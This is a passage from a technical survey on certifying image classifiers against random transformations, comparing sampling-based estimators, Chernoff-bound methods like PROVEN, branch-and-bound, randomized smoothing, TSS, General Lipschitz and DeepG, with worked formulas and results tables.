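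For one handwritten digit with pixel noise of up to 0.15, the gradient method used 10 moves per round and came close to a reference estimate that took heavy computation. The splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per round, and its estimates were far too low with fewer. For the network ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph, splitting returned a failure probability of zero even at the settings that used the most computation, while the gradient method found failures.

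Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and converges to $p$ as the number of copies grows. Neither property gives an upper confidence bound at a finite sample size. The published algorithm also uses the current copies to choose each temperature adaptively, which generally introduces some bias.

### When steering misses the failures

All three methods rely on the lead decreasing gradually toward the failures. For the previous chapter's photograph with the narrow window, the lead is 0.6 at every angle outside a window 0.002 degrees wide, so it doesn't indicate which angles are nearer the failures. The last-particle method then accepts unmoved duplicates as replacements. Even if every random step tried a new angle, all 2,760 would miss the window with probability $0.9999^{2760} \approx 76\%$. In that case, the method would certify the photograph at $10^{-10}$, although its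 failure probability is $10^{-4}$.

No cleverer search can fix this in general. Divide the transformations into $J$ equally likely cells, each slightly more probable than $\varepsilon$, and take any method that certifies a network which never fails after at most $n$ runs. Those runs visit at most $n$ cells, so there is some cell that the method visits with probability at most $n/J$. Now change the network so that it fails throughout that cell. Unless the method happens to test a transformation there, it sees the same outputs and gradients as before and issues a false certificate. Keeping the error level below $\alpha$ therefore requires

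$$n \ge (1-\alpha)J \approx \frac{1-\alpha}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 10 billion runs at $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$. Steering can remove the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from the cost of plain sampling, but not the factor $1/\varepsilon$, unless the certifier assumes something about the network. It remains very useful for finding failures, since a failure that it finds is real whatever the quality of the samples.

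### A Chernoff bound from the weights

A method that reads the weights can detect a narrow window without testing an angle inside it. PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, starts from existing verifiers that enclose a network's output between two linear functions. Suppose that each pixel $x_i$ receives independent noise $w_i$, symmetric around zero and never larger than $r$. The verifier supplies numbers $A_i$ and $\mu$ such that, for all noise within these limits, the lead over a given rival is at least

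$$\mu + \sum_i A_i w_i.$$

If the lead is zero or negative, this sum must be too. A Chernoff bound on the sum gives

$$p \le e^{-t\mu}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tA_iw_i}\big] \le \exp\Big(-t\mu + \frac{t^2r^2}{2}\sum_i A_i^2\Big).$$

The second step uses a standard inequality by Hoeffding for quantities with mean zero between $-r$ and $r$. If $\mu$ is positive, the best temperature turns the bound into

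$$p \le \exp\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\sum_i A_i^2}\Big).$$

When there are several rival classes, the certifier adds up their bounds. PROVEN needs no sampling, because the noise distribution is given and the linear function is computed from the network's weights. It replaces the network's output with a sum of random quantities with known distributions, so it can bound the moment generating function analytically, whereas CC-Cert has to estimate its own.

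Independent noise rarely pushes every pixel in the harmful direction at once. For a digit with 784 pixels and all $A_i$ equal to 1, the worst case lowers the sum by $784r$, but with probability at least 99.99% it falls by less than $120r$. If the linear function stayed the same, the tolerable noise would be 6.5 times as large as the worst case allows. Lowering the allowed failure probability from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-10}$ would reduce the tolerable noise by a factor of only 1.6.

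The measured gains are far smaller because the linear function gets looser as the noise limit grows. For a network with two layers of 20 units, PROVEN raised the certified noise limit from 0.027 to 0.049, a gain of 79%. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 11%. In the first network, accepting a failure probability of 95% instead of 0.01% raised the certified limit only from 0.049 to 0.053. Nearly all the remaining looseness comes from the linear approximation, so a better concentration inequality would hardly help.

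The linear function is valid only inside a box, but Gaussian noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the box's half-width, so that the noise on any one pixel stays inside at least 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent pixels at this limit, only about 12% of noisy images lie wholly inside the box. A sound certificate would add the probability of leaving the box to the bound. If the tolerance is 0.01% and half of it is kept for the linear bound, the box would have to extend about 5.4 standard deviations from its center.

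Couellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks*, also carries a Chernoff bound through the layers, but uses the network's local rate of change. The principle is simple. If the output changes by at most $\kappa$ times the size of the noise $\|w\|$, then an output change of $d$ or more requires $\|w\| \ge d/\kappa$, and therefore

$$\Pr[\text{output change} \ge d] \le e^{-td/\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\|w\|}\big].$$

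The expectation again involves only the noise, so computing it requires no sampling of the network. The bound is valid if $\kappa$ is a proven limit. Couellan estimates the local variation at the training points, which does not establish how fast the output changes elsewhere. Couellan also uses the resulting condition as a penalty during training. A related paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, tests the approach on three public regression datasets.

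### Splitting the network into linear cases

Most of the looseness in PROVEN's bounds comes from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sign of a unit's input is uncertain, the verifier has to bound the unit's output between two straight lines. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) treats the two signs as separate cases, so that the unit is linear in each.

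Suppose the classifier's lead is $0.4 - \max(0, u)$, where $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The unit's output, $\max(0, u)$, lies between 0 and $(u+1)/2$, so the lead lies between $-0.1 - u/2$ and 0.4. The lower bound is positive only for $u < -0.2$ and the upper bound is always positive, so the failure probability could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Splitting the range at $u = 0$ makes the bounds exact. If $u$ is negative, the lead is 0.4 and the classifier never fails. If $u$ is positive, the lead is $0.4 - u$ and the classifier fails for $u \ge 0.4$. The upper and lower limits on the failure probability are then both 30%.

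A real network has thousands of such units. BaB-prob keeps a list of cases with a lower and an upper limit for each, adds up the limits, and splits the case with the widest gap between its limits. It stops when the totals are enough to determine whether $p$ is within the tolerance. It must eventually stop because there are finitely many units, though the number of cases can double with each unit.

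The table shows how often each method returned a verdict at a tolerance of 5%, with Gaussian noise and a limit of 120 seconds per problem. Average times are in brackets, and the BaB-prob column gives the better of its two versions. PV splits the range of the inputs instead of the units.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% (0.02 s) | 23% (92 s) | 100% (6 s) |
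| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% (0.05 s) | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% (0.05 s) | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% (0.03 s) | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |

Splitting units works better for images, and splitting inputs works better when there are only a few of them.

The implementation still uses sampling, however, because calculating the probability of each case exactly was too slow. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated it from 100,000 random draws. They report a confidence above 99.99% for over 99.5% of the solved problems, but their formula treats estimated variances as exact, and the program may keep running until the confidence is high enough, without correcting for the repeated checks. Running the network on 100,000 noisy images would determine a failure probability near 5% to within about 0.3 percentage points at a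 similar confidence, so BaB-prob has no clear advantage over a plain count at this tolerance. It would have one at much smaller tolerances if the program calculated the case probabilities exactly.

### Boxes with a known verdict

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes. A standard verifier called CROWN checks whether a box is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. For Gaussian inputs, the probability of a box follows from a textbook formula, so

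$$\sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}}\Pr[\text{box}] \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{safe boxes}}\Pr[\text{box}].$$

These "probabilistic hulls" also deal correctly with the tails of the Gaussian distribution, because everything outside the boxes counts as undecided.

To choose where to cut a box, the method runs the network on random points, keeps mainly those close to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and fits a regression tree that proposes cuts along this boundary. Halving every box would waste computation far from the boundary. The method then repeats the process in the undecided box with the largest probability. Poor samples lead to poor cuts, which widen the bounds on the failure probability but cannot make them wrong.

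On one ACAS Xu network, the method placed the failure probability between 0% and 1.5% in 47 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier method limited to ReLU networks, gave 0.3% to 6.6% in 316 seconds, and simple halving ran out of time after two hours. Li and colleagues had chosen their settings on this same network, but their upper limit was also lower than ProbStar's on the other eight networks. ProbStar's lower limit was higher on eight of the nine. Since neither method has an error level, an engineer can combine their results to bound $p$ between 0.3% and 1.5% for the first network.

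The upper limits on the nine networks ranged from 1.5% to 8.7%, far above the small failure probabilities these methods are meant to bound. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the upper and lower limits were still 8 to 65 percentage points apart after 13 to 34 seconds. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach is impractical for noise on every pixel of a photograph.

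### From pixel noise to rotations

None of these methods has published tests on rotated images, though some could handle them without much change.

| Method | What a random rotation would require | Inputs in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting | random steps in the angle | uniform pixel noise, ranges of sensor values |
| Last particle | a formula that turns a Gaussian number into an angle | uniform pixel noise, ranges of sensor values |
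| Gradient-informed estimator | the same, and a differentiable rotation routine | uniform pixel noise |
| PROVEN | linear limits on the rotated pixels | bounded and Gaussian pixel noise |
| Couellan's bound | a limit on how fast the output changes with the angle | random noise |
| BaB-prob | the rotation written as layers that it can bound | Gaussian noise |
| Probabilistic hulls | intervals of angles that CROWN can check | Gaussian noise on a few inputs |

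PROVEN handles brightness shifts more easily than rotations, because adding $\theta$ to every pixel changes the linear bound to $\mu + \theta\sum_i A_i$. The failure probability $p$ is at most the share of shifts that make this bound zero or negative. But all the pixels change by the same amount, so their effects don't cancel as independent changes would. If $\theta$ is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, accepting a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ extends the certified range by only 0.02% over the worst case for the same linear function. PROVEN gains most from hundreds of independent disturbances, but a rotation or a brightness shift has only one parameter.

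## How do these certificates differ from randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing also counts wrong labels on random copies of an input, but it draws a worst-case conclusion from the count. That conclusion applies to a new classifier that takes a vote over the network's labels for noisy copies, rather than to the network itself.

### A vote over noisy copies

Call the original network $h$ the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and define the smoothed classifier $g$ by the most frequent label:

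$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_w\big[h(x+w) = c\big], \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The certifier estimates these probabilities by sampling. A batch of 100 noisy copies suggests the winning label $c$. A fresh batch of 100,000 copies then gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound $U$ on the probability that $h$ returns any other label. If $U$ is below one half, then with confidence $1-\alpha$

$$g(x+v) = c \quad\text{for every change } v \text{ with}\quad \|v\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-U),$$

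where $\|v\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $U = 10\%$, the radius $R$ is 0.64.

The general form of the theorem uses a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

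Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A = U$ gives the simpler formula.

### Why a failure probability implies a radius

Let $v$ be a change of length $r$, and let $A$ be the set of displacements from $x$ at which the base classifier errs. Noise centred on $x$ lands in $A$ with probability at most $U$. The vote at $x+v$ uses noise centred on $x+v$, so we need to know how much this shift can increase the probability of landing in $A$.

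The density of the moved noise at a displacement $z$, divided by the density of the original noise, is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{v\cdot z}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $v$, and it grows with that distance. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the set that gains the most probability therefore consists of everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$. For this set to have probability $U$ at the start, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-U)$, which is exactly $R$. After the move it is only $R - r$ away, and the probability of an error is

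$$1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{R-r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays below one half as long as $r < R$. The correct label then still wins the vote.

Because a classifier with such a flat boundary could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone, as Cohen and colleagues also prove.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the Clopper-Pearson bound is $U = 1 - 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-5}$, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify for any image, even if the base classifier never errs. The table shows how many samples each radius requires when they all get the same label.

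| Radius | Failure probability to rule out | Samples needed at $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 15.9% | 40 |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 301 |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13% | 5,114 |
| $4\sigma$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 218,000 |
| $5\sigma$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 24 million |
| $6\sigma$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 7 billion |

This is the limit $\ln(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ from the chapter on counting failures, with the tolerance $\varepsilon$ converted to a radius. Cohen and colleagues say certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives 218,000.

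Raising $\sigma$ enlarges the radius without extra samples, but the added noise also obscures the image. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. With $\sigma = 1$, they certified 12% at a radius of 3.0, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%. Ordinary networks do badly under such noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. Other work, including *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), uses a generative model to remove the noise before passing the image to the base classifier.

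### One count, two conclusions

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to estimate the probability $p$ that the base classifier $h$ fails, with Gaussian noise as the distribution of transformations. The bound $p \le U$ certifies that $h$ is probabilistically robust at tolerance $U$. The smoothing theorem adds a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier $g$ but not for $h$, which may even mislabel the unaltered photograph, since a single point has probability zero under the noise.

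The two methods tolerate very different failure probabilities. A failure probability of 16% would be alarming in a deployed network, but it is low enough for randomized smoothing to certify a radius of $1\sigma$, because smoothing classifies by majority vote.

Suppose a base classifier errs in narrow bands of brightness that make up 10% of every part of the pixel range. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier by taking a vote of the base classifier's predictions over Gaussian brightness shifts. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 40% of the full range, the new classifier's label provably stays the same for shifts of up to about 50%, but the base classifier still errs on one shift in ten.

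The reverse can also happen. Suppose another base classifier is right for all shifts within ±40% and wrong for all others. If the shifts are drawn uniformly from that range, its failure probability is zero. But 32% of the Gaussian shifts fall outside the range, so the vote is certified only for shifts up to 19%.

### Smoothing over brightness instead of pixels

Certificates based on pixel noise cover everyday transformations poorly. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so brightening all of them by $b$ changes the image by a Euclidean distance of $388b$. A radius of 3.0, the largest in the results above, therefore covers a uniform brightness shift of at most 0.8%.

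*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, classifies an image by a vote over randomly transformed copies. If an attacker brightens the image by $b$ and the classifier then adds a random shift $w$, the total shift is $b + w$. The attacker has only moved the centre of the noise, so the randomized smoothing proof applies in one dimension. With noise of standard deviation $\tau$, the certificate covers all shifts smaller than $\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(1-U)$, where $U$ is the upper bound on the error rate under that noise. At $\tau = 0.4$, certifying the range ±40% requires $U$ to be below 15.9%, which allows about 15,500 errors in 100,000 samples.

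The shifts add up exactly only if pixel values can go outside the range from 0 to 1, as TSS assumes. If the software clips values to that range, brightening a picture by 40% and then darkening it by 40% does not restore the original.

The argument extends to every resolvable transformation, the kind that General Lipschitz requires, in which two applications merge into one:

$$T_b\big(T_a(x)\big) = T_{\gamma(a,b)}(x) \quad\text{for every image } x.$$

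The function $\gamma$ must also be smooth and invertible in $b$. For brightness, $\gamma(a,b) = a+b$. Combined changes of brightness and contrast are resolvable but do not simply add up. If $T_{(k,b)}(x) = e^k(x+b)$, then applying $(k_1,b_1)$ followed by $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

The attacker's contrast change $k_1$ rescales the classifier's later brightness noise $b_2$, and TSS corrects for this before it computes the certified range.

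Applying two Gaussian blurs in sequence adds their squared radii. Since the squared radius cannot be negative, TSS draws it from an exponential distribution. The same Neyman-Pearson argument then gives a certified range of $-s\ln(2U)$, where $s$ is the distribution's standard deviation. With 100,000 unanimous samples, this range is $8.9s$, compared with 3.8 standard deviations for Gaussian noise.

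The sample limit explains one result in the TSS experiments. Li and colleagues tried to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet with three noise levels and 100,000 samples per image.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 100 pixels in standard deviations | Certified | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 5.0 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| 30 pixels | 3.3 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| 40 pixels | 2.5 | 55.4% | 70.0% |

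With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, 100,000 samples are too few to certify any classifier against shifts beyond 76 pixels, so the zero in the first row is not evidence about the network's robustness.

### Rotation and the interpolation error

Rotation is not resolvable because it interpolates between pixels, so rotating an image twice generally doesn't give the same image as rotating it once by the total angle. The randomized smoothing proof therefore fails for a vote over random angles, because it requires that rotating the input only shift the centre of the angle distribution.

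Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, address the mismatch with a second layer of smoothing, over pixel noise, to account for the interpolation error. One version of their method estimates a bound on this error from training images, so its guarantee holds with high probability for a random image, not for each particular image.

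Another version handles the case where the classifier receives a picture that someone may already have rotated. With pixel noise this causes no difficulty, because if the received picture is within the radius around the original, the original is also within that radius around the received picture. But rotating the received picture back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a set that contains every original that could have produced the received picture, and bound the interpolation error over the whole set.

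TSS starts from the original and votes only over pixel noise. It certifies a range of angles as follows.

1. Rotate the photograph to each angle $\theta_i$ on a fixed grid.
2. Compute the smoothing radius $R_i$ around each rotated copy and check that all copies get the same label as the original.
3. Find an upper limit $M$ on the distance, in pixel values, between any rotated picture in the range and the nearest copy on the grid.
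4. Issue the certificate if $M$ is smaller than every $R_i$.

For instance, if every radius is at least 0.3 and every rotated picture is within 0.2 of a copy on the grid, no angle in the range can change the vote.

To find $M$, TSS measures the distances on a much finer grid and bounds how much they can change between grid points with a Lipschitz constant, calculated from the differences between neighbouring pixels. This step rotates images without running the network. With 556 angles and 200 finer points between neighbouring angles, it takes less than two seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. The method resembles the earlier proof from a grid and a Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't need a limit on how fast the deep network's output can change, because smoothing provides that part of the proof.

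The second step takes a lot of computation. TSS draws up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, or 5.6 million for 556 angles, though it moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius is large enough. Each radius is a bound estimated from samples, so 99.9% joint confidence requires an error level that covers all the angles and repeated checks. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

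### General Lipschitz

Many resolvable transformations have no convenient formula for the certified range. General Lipschitz, the method of Oseledets and colleagues, computes the range numerically instead. Let $H(\beta)$ be the probability that the base classifier predicts the correct label after an attacker applies a transformation with parameter $\beta$. The attack succeeds only if $H$ falls to one half, so bounding how fast $H$ can fall is enough to certify a range of $\beta$.

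For Gaussian brightness noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the steepest possible fall is

$$|H'(\beta)| \le \frac{1}{\tau}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(H(\beta))\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This means that $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ changes by at most $1/\tau$ per unit of brightness. It starts at $\Phi^{-1}(H(0))$ and equals zero when $H$ is one half, so $H$ cannot fall to one half before $\beta$ reaches $\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(H(0))$, the same range as before.

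For other transformations, such as gamma correction, which raises pixel values to a power, General Lipschitz simulates random parameters and calculates how a small move by the attacker would change the likelihood of each. Sorting these values identifies the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. Adding up these worst-case losses along a path from no change to $\beta$ gives a condition on $H(0)$ that, if met, certifies every parameter on the path. The certifier does this calculation only once for each transformation and network.

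The stated confidence of 99.9% covers only the estimate of $H(0)$ from 1,000 samples. The limits on the fall also come from simulation, but the certificate does not account for their error. Oseledets and colleagues show plots in which simulating more values barely changes the result, which is reassuring but does not bound the error. They also discuss an inequality that bounds the error in the simulated distribution function, which would require about 38,000 values for a precision of 0.01 and 3.8 million for 0.001. This inequality still would not bound the error in the function's inverse, which the method uses.

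Like rotation, scaling is not resolvable, so the method cannot certify it. *GSmooth*, an alternative from 2022, trains a second network to imitate such transformations.

### Certified accuracies on ImageNet

The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the whole range. Both methods use ResNet-50 or similar base networks trained on transformed or noisy images.

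| Transformation | TSS | General Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 70.0% (±40%) | 69% (±40%) |
| Contrast and brightness | 61.4% (±40% each) | 62% (±40% each) |
| Blur | 51.6% (squared radius up to 36) | 59% (parameter from 1 to 4) |
| Shift | 50.0% (up to 100 pixels) | 49% (up to 56 pixels per axis) |
| Gamma correction | not tested | 66% (power from 1 to 2) |
| Blur, shift, contrast and brightness | 32.8% (up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20% each) | 20% (1 to 3, 3 pixels per axis, ±5% and ±10%) |
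| Rotation | 30.4% (±30°) | not possible |
| Scaling | 26.4% (±30%) | not possible |

TSS has the higher figure for the combination of four changes, even though its ranges are wider in every parameter. Oseledets and colleagues leave this TSS entry blank in their comparison.

They also report only 28% for TSS on shifts of up to 56 pixels per axis. Li and colleagues had published 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, which is a larger region because the longest shift in the 56-pixel test is 79 pixels. Both methods use the same formula for Gaussian noise and additive transformations, so the theory cannot explain why General Lipschitz does better here. The difference must come from the networks, the noise levels, the treatment of image borders or the sampling.

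Recent progress in smoothing has mostly concerned changes other than transformations, such as pixel noise. For this kind of noise, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the confidence bounds on the class probabilities, which helps when several labels compete. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tracks how pixel noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nearly a tenth of the time.

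Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, object that methods like TSS cover only transformations chosen in advance. Their method finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and shapes the noise to match the differences among them. The certificate then covers an ellipsoid that is long in the directions in which similar images vary. On a task of detecting smiles in photographs of faces, the method certified 92% of 100 test images at $\sigma = 0.5$, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

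In that comparison, $\sigma$ is the noise on every pixel for ordinary smoothing, but for the new method it multiplies the natural variation among similar images. For classification, an image counts as certified once the winning label provably has a majority, however small the certified region. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape chosen for the original image, but a classifier given an altered image would look up new neighbours and use a different shape. Niazi and colleagues state this condition and cite earlier work showing that certificates can be false when the noise varies with the input.

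### The cost of each prediction

Pautov and colleagues motivated CC-Cert by the computation a smoothed model needs. A network certified by counting failures or by CC-Cert still runs once per prediction, while a smoothed classifier runs on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. On ImageNet, a vote with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, and a certificate took 110 seconds.

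With few noisy copies, the vote can also be too close for the classifier to choose a label. At an error level of 0.001, it declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it decline without breaking the certificate, by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the correct label with barely more than half the votes.

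| Method | Certified model | Network runs per certificate | Runs per prediction | Permitted changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | the network itself | 6,905 for a tolerance of 0.001 | 1 | any that one can sample | at most a share $\varepsilon$ fails |
| CC-Cert | the network itself | 6,000 | 1 | any that one can sample | the same, if $C_v$ is small enough |
| Smoothing over pixel noise | a vote | 100,100 | 100 or more | all pixel changes within the radius | none changes the vote |
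| TSS, resolvable changes | a vote | about 100,000 | 100 or more | brightness, contrast, blur, shifts | none in the range changes the vote |
| TSS, rotation and scaling | a vote | up to 10,000 per grid point | 100 or more | rotation, scaling, some combinations | none in the range changes the vote |
| General Lipschitz | a vote | 1,000, after a one-off calculation | 100 or more | resolvable changes | the same, if the numerical limits are accurate |

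The unsmoothed network has the greatest advantage when the engineer uses the certificates to assess a model on a test set before deployment. It loses much of that advantage if the engineer wants a certificate for every incoming photograph, because each new photograph needs its own sample of transformations.

### When equal percentages mean different things

Pautov and colleagues took their network architectures and training procedure from TSS, and both groups tested handwritten digits rotated by up to 50 degrees. CC-Cert certified 97.6% of 500 digits and TSS certified 97.4%, a difference of one digit. But CC-Cert certified a plain network with a nominal tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which rises to 0.35% without the assumption on $C_v$, whereas TSS certified a vote that no rotation in the range can change.

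| Certified | Images | Range | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | digits | ±50° | CC-Cert: few rotations fool the network |
| 97.4% | digits | ±50° | TSS: no rotation changes the vote |
| 63.6% | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | TSS: no rotation changes the vote |
| 32.0% | CIFAR-10 | ±35° | PRoA: at most 5% of rotations move the class probabilities too far |
| 73% | Restricted ImageNet | ±30° | Fischer and colleagues: holds for random images with high probability |
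| 30.4% | ImageNet | ±30° | TSS: no rotation changes the vote |

On CIFAR-10, TSS has the higher percentage despite its stricter guarantee. Its base network was trained for the task, while PRoA was tested on an ordinarily trained network over a slightly wider range. The 73% figure comes from an easier version of ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that the same method reaches 16% on the full dataset, and only against randomly drawn rotations.

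A classifier with higher certified accuracy is not necessarily more robust. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, TSS certifies its smoothed network on 30.4% of images, while no certificate exists for the ordinary network. Yet the ordinary network labels 74.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the smoothed one. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, at 37.0% and 37.8%.

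## How do these certificates differ from deterministic verification?

Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee by replacing the network with a vote among its predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the input. Deterministic verification uses the original network's weights to prove that no transformation in a given range changes its label. This proof has no tolerance or error level. However, a verifier often fails to find a proof, even for a photograph that the network labels correctly at every angle.

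### Enclosing the images and bounding the lead

A deterministic verifier encloses all the transformed images in a simple set, propagates that set through the network layer by layer, and checks that the correct label scores higher than every other label throughout the resulting set.

Suppose the angle $\theta$ runs from 0 to 10 degrees and the network looks at a single pixel of brightness $x$. The verifier has established that

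$$0.18 + 0.05\,\theta \le x \le 0.22 + 0.05\,\theta,$$

and the lead of the correct label is

$$L = 0.6 - x + \max(0,\, 2x-1).$$

The last term is a ReLU unit. The smallest possible lead is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the label never changes.

To prove this, the verifier bounds $x$ between 0.18 and 0.72, so the unit's input $2x-1$ lies between −0.64 and 0.44. Since the input could have either sign, the verifier replaces the unit's output with a straight line below it. A common rule is to use zero if the input range extends further below zero than above it, and the input itself otherwise. Here the line is zero, which gives $L \ge 0.6 - 0.72 = -0.12$, so the proof fails.

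Splitting the range of angles in half makes the proof succeed. From 0 to 5 degrees, $x$ is at most 0.47, so the unit's output is zero and $L \ge 0.13$. From 5 to 10 degrees, the unit's input lies between −0.14 and 0.44. Under the rule, the lower bound on the unit's output is now the input itself, so $L \ge 0.6 - x + (2x - 1) = x - 0.4 \ge 0.03$. The lead is therefore positive over the whole range.

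The straight line, not the network, caused the failure at −0.12. In general, a failed proof means only that the verifier's lower limit on the lead is not positive. That limit may be lower than the true minimum lead, and the enclosure may contain images that no angle produces.

Limits that are functions of $\theta$ capture how pixels change together, which matters when there are many of them. Two pixels that both stay within the limits above brighten together and never differ by more than 0.04. A verifier that stores only the interval from 0.18 to 0.72 for each pixel has to allow a difference of 0.54.

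The bounds get looser as the input range widens, because more units have an uncertain sign and each of them adds a larger error. If a unit's input runs from $-r$ to $r$, the straight line that bounds its output from above is too high by up to $r/2$. The bounds also get looser with depth, because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The network's true output runs from −33 to about 18.9. The verifier CROWN, which carries linear bounds through the layers, gives −42 to 24.3, and plain intervals give −56 to 32.

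### DeepG: straight lines around each pixel

As an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a complicated curve, because the software interpolates between different neighbouring pixels at different angles. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines.

1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and find the line that stays below these values and as close to them as possible on average.
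2. Bound how far the line rises above the curve at angles outside the sample.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In one example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best linear lower bound on these five values is $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$. This line fails as a lower bound near zero, where it exceeds 1, the value of a white pixel. DeepG calculates that the line rises above the true curve by at most 0.10 and lowers it to $0.97 - 0.90\,\theta$.

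The second step makes the result a proof, and sampling affects only how tight the lines are. DeepG cuts the range into boxes and evaluates the violation at the centre of each. A bound on the slope then limits how much larger the violation can be elsewhere in the box. DeepG repeatedly splits the box where the violation could be largest, until the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen amount, 0.02 in the example. This applies the earlier argument from a grid and a Lipschitz constant to a pixel instead of the network's output. The slope of a pixel follows from the image and the rotation formula, so DeepG doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the deep network.

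DeepG then passes the lines to DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network. Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on about 100 images per setting and counted only those the network labelled correctly. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 87.8% of these images, compared with 28.4% with intervals instead of lines. An attack with 100 random rotations fooled the network on another 10.8%, which left 1.4% undecided.

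Combinations of transformations are much harder to certify. DeepG certified 34% of handwritten digits when their scale, angle, contrast and brightness could all change together, each within a few percent or degrees. The random attack fooled the network on none of the digits, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on the other 66%.

### Semantify-NN: the transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the transformation as part of the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of the network that turn a parameter into an image. An ordinary verifier can then treat the parameter as the input. If $b$ changes the brightness and $k$ the contrast, a pixel $x$ becomes

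$$\max(0, v) - \max(0, v-1), \qquad v = (1+k)\,x + b.$$

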